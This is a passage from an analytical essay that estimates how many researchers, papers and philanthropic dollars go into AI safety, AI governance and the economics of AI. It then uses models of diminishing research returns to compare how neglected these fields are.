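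Safety papers at ten AI conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers accepted. Over the same years, AI ethics papers, on subjects such as discrimination and privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213. These counts come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers to show how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black people. When Silva and Oduro repeated part of the work with a second model, it agreed with the first in 85% of cases on whether a paper was really about safety or ethics.

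A count based on a list of safety organisations would miss the people who do much of this research. Another group of volunteers classified papers from three of the same conferences and looked for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. Many of the researchers without such links presumably work at a university or company and spend only part of their time on safety, so it would take a survey to estimate how many full-time researchers they are equivalent to.

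Companies also publish a good deal of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic ones (14%). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and consistently gave policy and governance low priority.

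Funding has grown even faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. The foundation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These totals are higher than what grantees spend in a single year because some grants last several years. Redwood Research, for instance, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

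The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, lists eleven funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another. The totals include some policy work but leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be very large.

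Tripling grants does not triple the number of researchers within a year. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of the foundation's staff, says a new grantmaker will probably move more than $30 million in their first year, because so few people can assess proposals. Recruiters have a reason to stress the need for new staff, but money does now seem less scarce than people.

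### AI governance and strategy

McAleese counted another 500 full-time equivalents at 49 organisations in what he called non-technical AI safety. Far fewer of them do strategy research. His published table covers 45 of the organisations and 489 people: 223 in governance, 161 in research, 79 in advocacy, 20 in forecasting and 6 in other work. The governance group includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. The advocates include 20 at Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

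Adding research and forecasting gives 181 people. Even that is only a rough guide to the number of strategy researchers, since it includes 15 staff at a grant-making foundation and leaves out the 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that McAleese listed under governance.

In 2025 the head of an American lobbying group used public websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. The total was equivalent to 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. It left out government employees and professors without a link to a policy institute. The lobbyist, whose group had failed to get money from most of the main AI safety funders, wanted the field to move people from research into advocacy and did not publish the list of names. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred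 people worldwide do research on AI governance, and that many of them study current laws and policies.

Far fewer people work on specific strategic questions. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number working on many AI risks other than loss of control, such as the use of AI to concentrate power, is in the tens. It similarly estimates that dozens of researchers work full-time on the part of macrostrategy relevant to AI.

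Paper counts are a poor measure of this area's size, because people who study AI governance mostly write for policymakers, law journals and think tanks rather than machine-learning conferences. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified over six years, 21 were mainly about policy and governance and 6 about strategy and forecasting. They classified another 140 papers, on regulation and standards, under ethics.

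The balance has shifted from technical towards non-technical work. McAleese's 2022 estimate was 300 technical people and 100 others. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* reports a similar split in early 2023, with about 400 people (90% confidence interval 200 to 1,000) working directly on existential risk from AI, three quarters of them in technical research. By 2025, McAleese estimated that there were fewer than five technical people for every four others. His estimates probably exaggerate the growth of both groups, because he has become better at finding organisations.

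### Economists and other social scientists

Economists usually circulate their research as working papers before a journal publishes it. RePEc, a free index of economics research, sends subscribers lists of new papers by subject, including *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The issues of 15 June, 22 June, 29 June and 20 July 2026 contained 15, 16, 22 and 28 papers, an average of about 20. The list usually comes out weekly, which suggests roughly 1,000 papers a year. For comparison, *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of how economists use AI in their work, covers about 1,200 papers on all subjects that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued in 2025.

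Four issues from one summer are a small sample, and RePEc defines AI papers broadly. Some study effects on society, such as "Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand". Others are about using AI as a research tool, such as "AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments", so the list overstates how many economists are studying AI's effects. It also leaves out many sociologists, psychologists and political scientists.

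Computer scientists also study AI's social effects, but mostly different ones from those economists study. Of the 4,226 ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data, 1,778 are about fairness and discrimination and 976 are about privacy and surveillance. Only 58 are about labour, including the work of preparing training data. Counting these papers with the economists' would make general social-effects research look even larger, but it wouldn't show that many more people study jobs or growth.

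The economics of transformative AI is a much smaller field, though its exact size is unclear. One participant in an online discussion guessed that fewer than a dozen economists took the subject seriously. That looks too low, since the NBER's conference volume alone has sixteen studies, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The Economics of Transformative AI (2025)*. In July 2026, over 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years (Fortune, 2026). Their signatures show that they are concerned about the subject, but don't show how many of them research it.

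A survey of university departments would miss many of the people who study AI's economic effects. The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026) describes most academic economists as "oddly uninterested" in AI, and says most of the leading economists who take it very seriously work outside universities. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ chief economists, but there seems to be no good figure for the size or budget of company economics programmes.

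Funding for this research is just as hard to separate from funding for other work. Coefficient Giving is giving Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, $68 million over three years. The money will pay for new programmes on the economics of AI, but also for a lot of testing and data collection. The OpenAI Foundation lists economic impact among its causes and plans to give away $1 billion across all of them in 2026. Schmidt Sciences supports an NBER project on measuring AI's economic effects. Central banks and statistical agencies pay for most of their work on AI out of their ordinary budgets, where it seldom appears as a separate item.

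| Area | People | Papers | Philanthropic funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety work | About 600 in 2025 (McAleese); around 1,000 on alignment and control (80,000 Hours) | 1,282 at ten conferences in 2025 (Silva and Oduro) | $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026, from the largest funder alone (Coefficient Giving) |
| AI governance and strategy | About 500 in 2025, including officials and campaigners (McAleese) | No good figure found | No good figure found |
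| Economics of transformative AI | No good figure found | No good figure found; 16 studies in the main collection (You On AI Field Guide) | No good figure found |
| General social-effects research | No good figure found | Roughly 1,000 economics working papers a year, including some that only use AI as a tool (RePEc) | No good figure found |

The missing figures are mostly for economic and social research. People who worry about neglected problems have counted technical safety researchers repeatedly since about 2017, because the small number was one of their main arguments for the work. Labour economists have had no similar reason to count themselves.

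### Where the lines are drawn

Any headcount depends on who counts as working on the problem. Lizka's warning against pairing a broad problem's importance with the effort spent on a narrow one applies well beyond AI. For example, it would be extremely valuable if governments and other powerful institutions made better decisions. Only a few people describe their job as "improving institutional decision-making", but auditors, civil servants, journalists and management researchers have worked on parts of that problem for generations. Anyone who leaves them out will greatly overestimate how many easy opportunities remain.

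80,000 Hours' estimates of how many people work on AI risk vary with how it describes the problem. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control. Its article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI, a broader group, and only tens work on each of several individual risks. These figures are compatible, but choosing among them could make AI risk look several times more or less neglected.

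On the economic and social side, "AI and society" is a crowded subject. It includes the thousand working papers a year on RePEc's list, most of the ethics papers at AI conferences, and the central bank staff who watch the labour market. "Political power after full automation" has perhaps a few dozen specialists. Anyone recommending the second subject should judge its importance only by what those specialists could affect, such as whether citizens keep some control over a government that no longer needs their taxes. They should not count all the ways in which AI will change people's lives.

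Relevant work by people outside the few dozen specialists should also count, at a discount. Political scientists have studied for decades how oil wealth lets rulers ignore their citizens, and historians have studied how elites lose power. A researcher on political power after full automation would use both. Labour economists' work should likewise count towards takeoff dynamics if it helps to explain them.

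The size of technical safety depends just as much on how it is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles by authors at American organisations between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Bosch, a maker of car parts, is among the companies that published the most, which suggests how wide the definition is. Silva and Oduro's narrower definition leaves out most work on making ordinary systems reliable, and gives 2,182 papers at their ten conferences. Only 28 of those are mainly about control, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

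So a critic can say technical safety has tens of thousands of papers, and a supporter can say it has 28. Neither number is a good measure of work on very powerful AI. Interpretability, which has 761 papers in Silva and Oduro's data, may prove essential for controlling such systems, and much of the research on deception appears in reports that never go to a conference. The labels are also unreliable for small categories. Volunteers who classified papers from three conferences put 101 in the same four categories, although some of the difference comes from their inclusion of papers from 2026.

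### How much academic research counts as safety work

Gavin Leech raised the same problem in 2020, when most estimates of the field counted only people with ties to effective altruism. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech argued that university researchers who never mention superintelligence still help make it safe. For example, methods for making a model's workings visible help improve today's products and appear in many plans for aligning much stronger systems. If such work counts, technical safety is less neglected than it looks.

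Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and then asked what share of their work was relevant. Let C be the share of it that goes into making AI more capable and S the share that goes into the safety of present systems. Let a be the share of capabilities work that also improves present safety, and b the share of present safety work that also helps with very advanced AI. Then

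relevant share = (C × a × b) + (S × b).

For illustration, suppose that C is 80%, S is 5%, a is 5% and b is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.4% + 0.5% = 0.9%, or 810 of the 90,000 people. Leech assumed that work on neighbouring problems is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, so the 810 count as 162 dedicated researchers. Leech cites a 2019 survey of safety research that included only about 110 researchers. With these values, academics would have contributed more than the people who considered safety research their main job. But if b is 1% instead of 10%, the academics count as only 16 dedicated researchers.

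Leech had little confidence in any particular estimate and thought the field was highly neglected even if the argument was right. Critics mostly accepted that some academic work helps, but thought the discount should be larger. Buck Shlegeris thought there was roughly a 30% chance that Leech's view of the relative contributions was about right. He thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working on other things seldom solve its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work by value. In the invented example, the academics would then be worth 47 dedicated researchers, and the right discount would be about 94%.

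Shlegeris also used Leech's own examples against the argument. Leech listed nine notable academic contributions from about two decades, then named two results from dedicated researchers in 2019 that seemed more significant. Another critic pointed out that almost any cause looks crowded if you count neighbouring subjects. Thousands of biologists study animals, and some of their findings bear on whether animals suffer, but it would be odd to conclude that farm animal welfare gets plenty of attention.

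Anyone who rejects Leech's argument because academics are "not even trying" to solve the alignment problem should also be reluctant to call research on takeoff dynamics crowded just because many labour economists study unemployment. Someone who accepts both kinds of spillover can still conclude that technical work is more neglected, but they need to estimate how much to discount each group's work rather than discount only the group that favours their conclusion.

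Leech's argument has become stronger since 2020. Leech said it was strongest if advanced AI resembled existing systems, and academics can now experiment on language models much like the ones that worry safety researchers. Most safety papers at the main conferences come from authors with no known link to a safety organisation. The boundary that Leech wanted to redraw has also shifted. Leech cited Stanford's Center for AI Safety as doing relevant work without mentioning alignment, and McAleese includes 20 people from it in his headcount. The critics' main point still stands, because a large literature on present models could contain little that works on much more capable ones.

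### Tomasik's premise then and now

Tomasik's premise that more people follow general economic and social trends than the technical details of AI was clearly true in 2014. McAleese's model gives an estimate of about 50 people in technical safety in 2015, though a reader who was in the field then thought there were at most 30. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people were working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017. The American government alone employed far more economists than that.

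The premise is still true, but it compares people who follow each subject rather than people who study it. By Leech's estimate, tens of thousands of academics follow the technical details of AI. Most of them do not work on safety, and most people who follow economic trends do not work on AI takeoff. Among people who study each subject directly, technical safety is now the larger field, with perhaps 1,000 people. McAleese's table lists 181 in non-technical research and forecasting, and many of those study something other than takeoff dynamics. Even counting all their work on AI, economists produce roughly 1,000 working papers a year, no more than the number of safety papers that ten conferences accepted in 2025.

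Tomasik's conclusion that takeoff dynamics are more crowded than technical safety therefore depends more on spillover from general research than it did when he wrote in 2014. General research then had to contribute as much as a few dozen specialists for takeoff dynamics to receive more effort. It now has to contribute as much as 700 or 800, because about 1,000 people work in technical safety and at most a few hundred study takeoff directly. That is possible, because many more economists study AI than in 2014, but most of them study the effects it has had so far.

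## How fast the value of research falls as a field grows

If returns are logarithmic, the next person to join a field of 1,000 people adds a fifth as much as they would in an equally important field of 200. If returns diminish more slowly, the smaller field has less of an advantage. Anyone who favors a field because fewer people work in it is assuming something about how steeply returns fall, though few people state their assumption.

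### Why each doubling might add the same value

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, and a companion post, treated a field as a collection of separate problems. Each problem has a difficulty, which is the work it takes to solve, and a benefit. He made three assumptions:

- The difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000.
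- Harder problems are on average worth neither more nor less than easier ones.
- No single problem is worth far more than all the others.

Suppose a field has ten problems at each of four levels of difficulty, every problem is worth one unit, and researchers solve the easiest first.

| Difficulty of each problem (person-years) | Work to solve all ten | Total work so far | Total value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
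| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,110 | 40 |

Each level adds ten units of value, and finishing it takes about ten times as much total work as finishing the one before. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling of total work adds about three units.

The general version takes only a little calculus. Let the number of problems with difficulty near x be proportional to k/x, which spreads them evenly over orders of magnitude, and let b be the average benefit of solving one. Leaving out constants, the work needed to solve everything up to difficulty D is

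R = k × D,

and the value of doing so is

b × k × ln(D).

Since D is R/k, the value is b × k × ln(R), again leaving out a constant. This is the logarithmic rule, with b × k as the weight w. A field therefore has a high weight if its problems are valuable or if it has many at each level of difficulty.

Researchers rarely know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt considered two extremes. Researchers who knew everything would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of work. The ratios of benefit to work also span several orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning applies to them. Researchers who knew nothing would work on every problem at once. Returns were roughly logarithmic in both cases, so he expected the same for real researchers, whose knowledge falls somewhere in between.

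### A simulated field

Cotton-Barratt tried the model in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125. Together they take about 2,610 units. His post gives 2,484, which leaves out the hardest problem.

If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the next problem after R units of effort takes 1 + R/20 units to solve. That is 11 units when R is 200, 51 when it is 1,000 and 101 when it is 2,000. The marginal return is one problem divided by this effort, so it falls by a factor of 4.6 between 200 and 1,000 units, and by a factor of 2.0 between 1,000 and 2,000. Under the logarithmic rule, the factors would be 5 and 2.

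The rule fits less well if researchers divide their effort equally among all unsolved problems. After 200 units of effort they have solved 16 problems, and the next solution takes another 8.7 units. After 1,000 units they have solved 58 and the next takes 33.9, so the marginal return has fallen to about a quarter of its level at 200 units, while the rule predicts a fifth. After 2,000 units they have solved 81 and the next takes 47.1, so the marginal return has fallen by a factor of 1.4 since 1,000 units, while the rule predicts a factor of 2.

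Returns fall less in this version because the field is running out of problems, so researchers can concentrate on the few that remain. With 200 problems instead of 100, returns fall by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, which is close to the rule. Cotton-Barratt doubted that many real fields behave like the 100-problem version, because answering one question usually raises others.

### Where the rule breaks down

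The w/R rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. In the simulation where the easiest problems are solved first, doubling total effort from 10 to 20 units raises the effort needed for the next solution only from 1.5 to 2 units, so the marginal return falls by a quarter instead of the half implied by the rule. After 2,610 units, nothing is left to gain, but the rule still gives a positive return.

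Cotton-Barratt cites some evidence that returns fall more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields the first number grew with the logarithm of the total, but in young fields it grew with the square root. If a field becomes four times as large, the next person adds half as much as before under the square-root relationship and a quarter as much under the logarithmic one. Counting first-rate contributors is a rough way to measure progress, as Cotton-Barratt admits. But AI strategy is a young field, so the value of adding people to it may fall more slowly than w/R implies.

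A single discovery can also matter far more than the rest. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) charted the progress of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024, programmers reduced the computing power it needed to reach a given standard of play, mostly in small steps, but the introduction of neural networks in 2020 produced a large gain. The average gain from each doubling of effort describes such uneven progress poorly. Alignment might be similar if one new method solves most of the problem.

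The assumption that benefit is unrelated to difficulty matters just as much. If a problem that took ten times as much work were also worth ten times as much, returns would not diminish. If companies will solve the easy alignment problems, and the hard ones determine whether very powerful AI is safe, returns to technical work should fall more slowly than w/R implies. If the easy problems are also the most valuable, returns should fall faster.

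### Whether research gets harder over time

If returns to research are logarithmic and the effort going into a field grows by a constant percentage each year, the field should make the same amount of progress every year. Cotton-Barratt recounts that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, writing in 1978, observed this pattern in science. First-rate discoveries accumulated at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, and Rescher inferred that returns must be logarithmic.

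*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines a similar pattern across American industries. It defines research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in something, such as crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. It usually estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. If returns were exactly logarithmic, productivity would have fallen only 23-fold, so returns have diminished somewhat faster than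 the logarithmic rule predicts.

New drugs roughly fit the rule. Bloom and colleagues report that research effort grew ninefold after 1970, while the number of drugs approved per researcher had fallen elevenfold by 2007. Approvals then picked up, and by 2014 the decline since 1970 was fivefold.

Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of cancer research by dividing the years of life saved per 100,000 people by the number of published clinical trials. This figure rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. They suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find at first. A young field like AI strategy could be at that stage, although an early rise in one branch of medicine is weak evidence for this.

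These results depend on how one measures progress. Bloom and colleagues count each doubling of chip density as equal progress, whether it adds a thousand transistors or a billion. Measured by transistors added, each researcher has become far more productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. Anyone who applies their findings to AI safety also has to choose a unit of progress. Cutting the probability of a catastrophe from 40% to 20% averts 20 times as much expected harm as cutting it from 2% to 1%, though both halve the risk.

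Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. They point out that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and other factors. Fort and colleagues instead matched patents to Census Bureau records of all American private-sector firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, as did measures that give more weight to important patents. Among publicly traded firms, which Bloom and colleagues had also studied, the unweighted number of patents per dollar fell, but those firms account for a shrinking share of American patents.

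Economists using Census Bureau data found a similar result for manufacturing, where the marginal return to research and development rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025). They attributed disappointing productivity growth to technological rivalry, in which new ideas make older ones obsolete faster.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms can patent trivial ones and keep important ones secret. Fort and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that the link between a firm's patents and its growth has not weakened. Their results make it hard to claim that ideas have become scarcer everywhere. For AI research, this would mean that an old field can still have valuable ideas left to find, and that the number of people now working in a field could be a better measure of how crowded it is than the total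 person-years spent on it.

### What happens when a field gets larger

A field with a long history may have few current members, and a new one may have many. Economists separate the effects of age and size with an equation that Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors, introduced in 1995. In the version that Erdil and colleagues use,

yearly growth in knowledge = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is the knowledge accumulated so far, I is the current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β expresses how much harder progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. The exponent λ expresses how much more a larger workforce achieves at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles this year's progress. If λ is ½, doubling the number of researchers raises it by only 41%, perhaps because many of them duplicate one another's work.

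The distinction matters when two fields have done the same amount of work at different speeds. A thousand people working for one year and a hundred working for ten years both amount to 1,000 person-years, so they count equally under the rule w/R. But if λ is ½ and problems do not get harder over time, the hundred people achieve about three times as much (10 × √100 = 100, against √1,000 = 32).

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, which assumes no loss from duplicated work, so they attributed the whole decline in research productivity to accumulated knowledge. They noted that duplication could be a bigger problem when a field doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. AI safety may face that problem now, since Coefficient Giving expected to roughly triple its commitments in 2026.

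Other research gives more weight to size than to age. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found only weakly diminishing returns as ideas accumulate, and another that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. Fort and colleagues estimated that a firm that doubled its research spending got about 20% more patents at the start of their study period and about 39% more by the mid-2010s. Returns therefore diminished as research budgets grew in both periods, though they improved over time.

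By the later figure, a firm that spends four times as much gets nearly half as many patents from its next dollar. Under the logarithmic rule, it would get a quarter as many. However, these are correlations within firms, and one firm's extra patents may mean fewer for its rivals, so returns across a whole field could fall faster.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied whole fields directly, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected a large volume of papers to hold back new ideas in two ways. Overloaded readers and reviewers would judge new work by its relation to famous papers, and new ideas would face too much competition to gain attention gradually.

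Their results fit this account. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the following year's ranking when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000, so the same papers tend to stay on top in larger fields. New papers in large fields are also less likely to be disruptive. A paper is disruptive, roughly, if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. The table shows their estimates, with "highly disruptive" meaning the top 5% on this measure. The last column is the share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the number of papers.

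| Papers a year | Share that are disruptive | Share that are highly disruptive | Highly disruptive papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The first tenfold increase adds 272 highly disruptive papers a year and the next adds 240, which is close to logarithmic returns. But the number of papers that are disruptive at all rises much faster, from 490 to 2,700 to 13,000. How steeply returns diminish seems to depend on how important a discovery must be to count.

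Large fields also tend to be old, so Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of size and age in a supplement. Allowing for subject and year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, well below the 0.49 difference between the smallest and largest fields above. Size appears to matter, but less than the simple comparison suggests. Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes, and citations measure attention more than value.

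Technical safety and the economics of AI each produce on the order of 1,000 papers a year, which would put them among the small fields where new ideas still spread easily. But both belong to much larger disciplines. In 2025, safety papers at the ten AI conferences that Silva and Oduro examined competed for reviewers and readers with about 15 times as many other papers.

None of these studies measures how returns diminish in AI safety or AI strategy research, which would require measuring progress as well as effort. Cotton-Barratt shows how the calculation works for medicine. If research spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total resources yields 0.6 months of healthy life. AI safety has no measure comparable to life expectancy, and counting papers would not provide one, because a thousand papers on a method that fails with stronger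 models could leave people no safer.

Better statistics would not necessarily solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues tried to fit the equation to the productivity of the American economy, to computer chess and to other software. They report that measures of research effort often predict progress no better than assuming that effort makes no difference. They do not conclude that research is useless, because the data are noisy and nobody knows whose effort to count. For chess programs, one could count only the people who build the best ones or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, these two numbers can grow at very different rates.

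### How much problems differ in tractability

Without measurements, anyone comparing two areas has to guess how tractable each is. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) argues that these guesses should rarely differ by more than a factor of 100. Kwa wanted to stop people from dismissing a vastly more important problem by casually claiming that it is also vastly less tractable.

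Kwa assumes logarithmic returns and defines tractability as how much of a problem doubling the resources would solve, or how much it would raise the chance of solving it. He takes 10% as a baseline. If a problem were ten times as tractable, one doubling would almost certainly solve it, and people seldom find such an easy problem that is also important and neglected. If a problem were a tenth as tractable, each doubling would add only 1%, so a 10% chance of solving it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources.

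Kwa thought that most solvable problems are easier than that. For instance, Kwa expected that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have much more than a 10% chance of founding a Mars colony. Most problems people seriously consider should therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling of resources.

A problem can fall outside this range if it has no solution, if returns are far from logarithmic, or if nobody has a plan for solving it. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation because they had no way to begin. One commenter pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had said much the same about the core of the alignment problem. If the institute is right, doubling the number of alignment researchers might achieve far less than 1%. Researchers who expect current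 methods to be enough would put the figure much higher.

Very small fields may also be exceptions. Another commenter had considered recommending grants for adapting to extreme heat but could not find any organisations to fund, so a first doubling of spending there would have achieved little.

The range is also based on the assumption that more effort helps. According to a commenter, Luke Muehlhauser, who has overseen grants for AI governance, said that almost all the interventions he examines in the area are as likely to do harm as good. If so, the expected benefit of doubling the effort could be close to zero or negative. This concern applies more to campaigns and policies than to research, but strategy research is valuable largely because people act on it.

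Problems may look more similar than they are partly because of how people define them. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, but people don't usually describe global undernourishment as more than 90% solved. They tend to redefine a problem as the part that remains unsolved, which keeps the share that a doubling would solve similar across problems.

Even if Kwa is right, the range is hundredfold, so people can accept it and still disagree widely about AI. Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment and control, that 40 study political power after full automation, and that the two problems are equally important. The smaller field has a 25-fold advantage because of its size. But if doubling the alignment field would solve 25% of its problem and doubling the smaller field would solve 1%, the next researcher would add the same amount in either field. Both percentages are within Kwa's range.

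## Whether other people, or AI systems, would do the work later

A count of the people in a field today leaves out those who will join before anyone has to act on the answers. If they would reach the same result in time, reaching it now adds little, even if few people work in the field today. The rule that the next person adds w/R can account for this if R covers all the work a question will receive before its deadline, including future work.

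Suppose two equally important questions have each received 1,000 person-years of work, and 200 people are working on each. Governments will need an answer to the first question in three years and to the second in twenty. If staffing stays the same, the first will have received 1,600 person-years of work by its deadline and the second 5,000. An extra year of work is then worth about three times as much on the first question, even though the same number of people are working on each.

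An early result can be useful even if others would eventually have found it. Its value depends on what people decide before the others would have published. A study of youth hiring that appears two years early might change how a government trains school-leavers in 2027, while a study of how to divide up resources in space would probably change nothing in that time.

### Later researchers and near-sightedness

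In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied this reasoning to AI safety. He compared work that would help if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it took 20 to 70 years. People in later decades could still prepare for a late arrival, but only people working when he wrote could prepare for an early one.

He also thought researchers are near-sighted, in that the further ahead they look, the less they know about what would be useful. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he warned that work on distant scenarios might be "completely confused" because researchers had not been thinking about the right sort of thing. They have more leverage over near scenarios, which they can picture better.

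His main model expresses these points as a ratio:

value of work for early AI / value of work for late AI = P × N × T.

P is the probability that AI arrives early divided by the probability that it arrives late. N is the relevance of today's work to early AI divided by its relevance to late AI. T is the total work people will have done before AI arrives if it comes late, divided by the total if it comes early. Cotton-Barratt collected five to eight estimates of each ratio from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. On these estimates, work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely.

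That model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger as it grows. Work for late AI then loses its disadvantage, because today's work attracts more researchers over the decades. With the median estimates, it came out about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models. Individual estimates also varied widely (those for T ran from 1.4 to 30), so using one researcher's figures instead of another's could reverse the conclusion.

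His 20-year window ends in 2035, and an early arrival now looks far more likely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how people who used to fear a rogue superintelligence in perhaps a decade now fear one in the next few years. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, work for early AI would come out ahead by a factor of 15 in the main model and 3 in the growth model. But the other estimates have changed too. Funders and companies now spend heavily on safety for AI that may arrive soon, which makes T smaller.

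*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues against concentrating on the earliest scenarios. It points out that a longer wait gives people time to build up money and staff and to understand the problem better. Society would also have longer to deal with the other challenges AI brings, so preventing an AI takeover would lead to a better future. But Forethought expects authoritarian countries to control more of the future if AI arrives later. It concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if the critical period is two to ten years away, with direct work doing best at the shorter end of that range.

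This favours technical safety for somebody who can contribute almost at once, but less so for a graduate who needs five years of training first. Strategy research has a different timing problem, because other people have to act on its results before it has any effect. Governments may take years to negotiate a treaty on AI, so research meant to shape one has to be ready well before anybody needs the treaty.

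### The discount for questions AI may answer

Human researchers join a field over years, but AI systems could add the equivalent of thousands of researchers within months. A group of AI strategy researchers argued online that colleagues should therefore postpone many of the questions that will eventually matter most. They reasoned that there are already more open questions than people to work on them, and that AI will at some point greatly increase the capacity for strategy research. Work done today on a question that can wait until then may add very little. They guessed that capacity might reach 100 times its present level in about five years, though it could take anywhere from a year and a half to fifteen years.

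Suppose AI ends up doing 100 times as much work on a question as people have done so far, and does it in time. Total effort rises from R to 101R. With logarithmic returns, the next person-year today is then worth w/(101R), about 1% of what it would have been worth otherwise. If q is the probability that this happens,

expected value of the next person-year = (1 − q) × w/R + q × w/(101R).

If q is 50%, the next person-year on a question is worth 50.5% as much as one on an equally important question that has had the same effort and that AI will not overtake. If q is 90%, it is worth 10.9% as much. To make the last person-year add the same amount on every question, a funder should therefore give the 50% question about half the total effort given to the one AI will not overtake, and the 90% question about a tenth.

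Those fractions apply to total effort, including work already done. Suppose a question that AI will not overtake has received 300 person-years, and an equally important one with a 90% chance of being overtaken has received 10. The second should get about 30 in total, so the next person-year adds roughly three times as much there. The chance that AI will do the work later is a reason to put less total effort into a question, but a very small field can still be worth joining.

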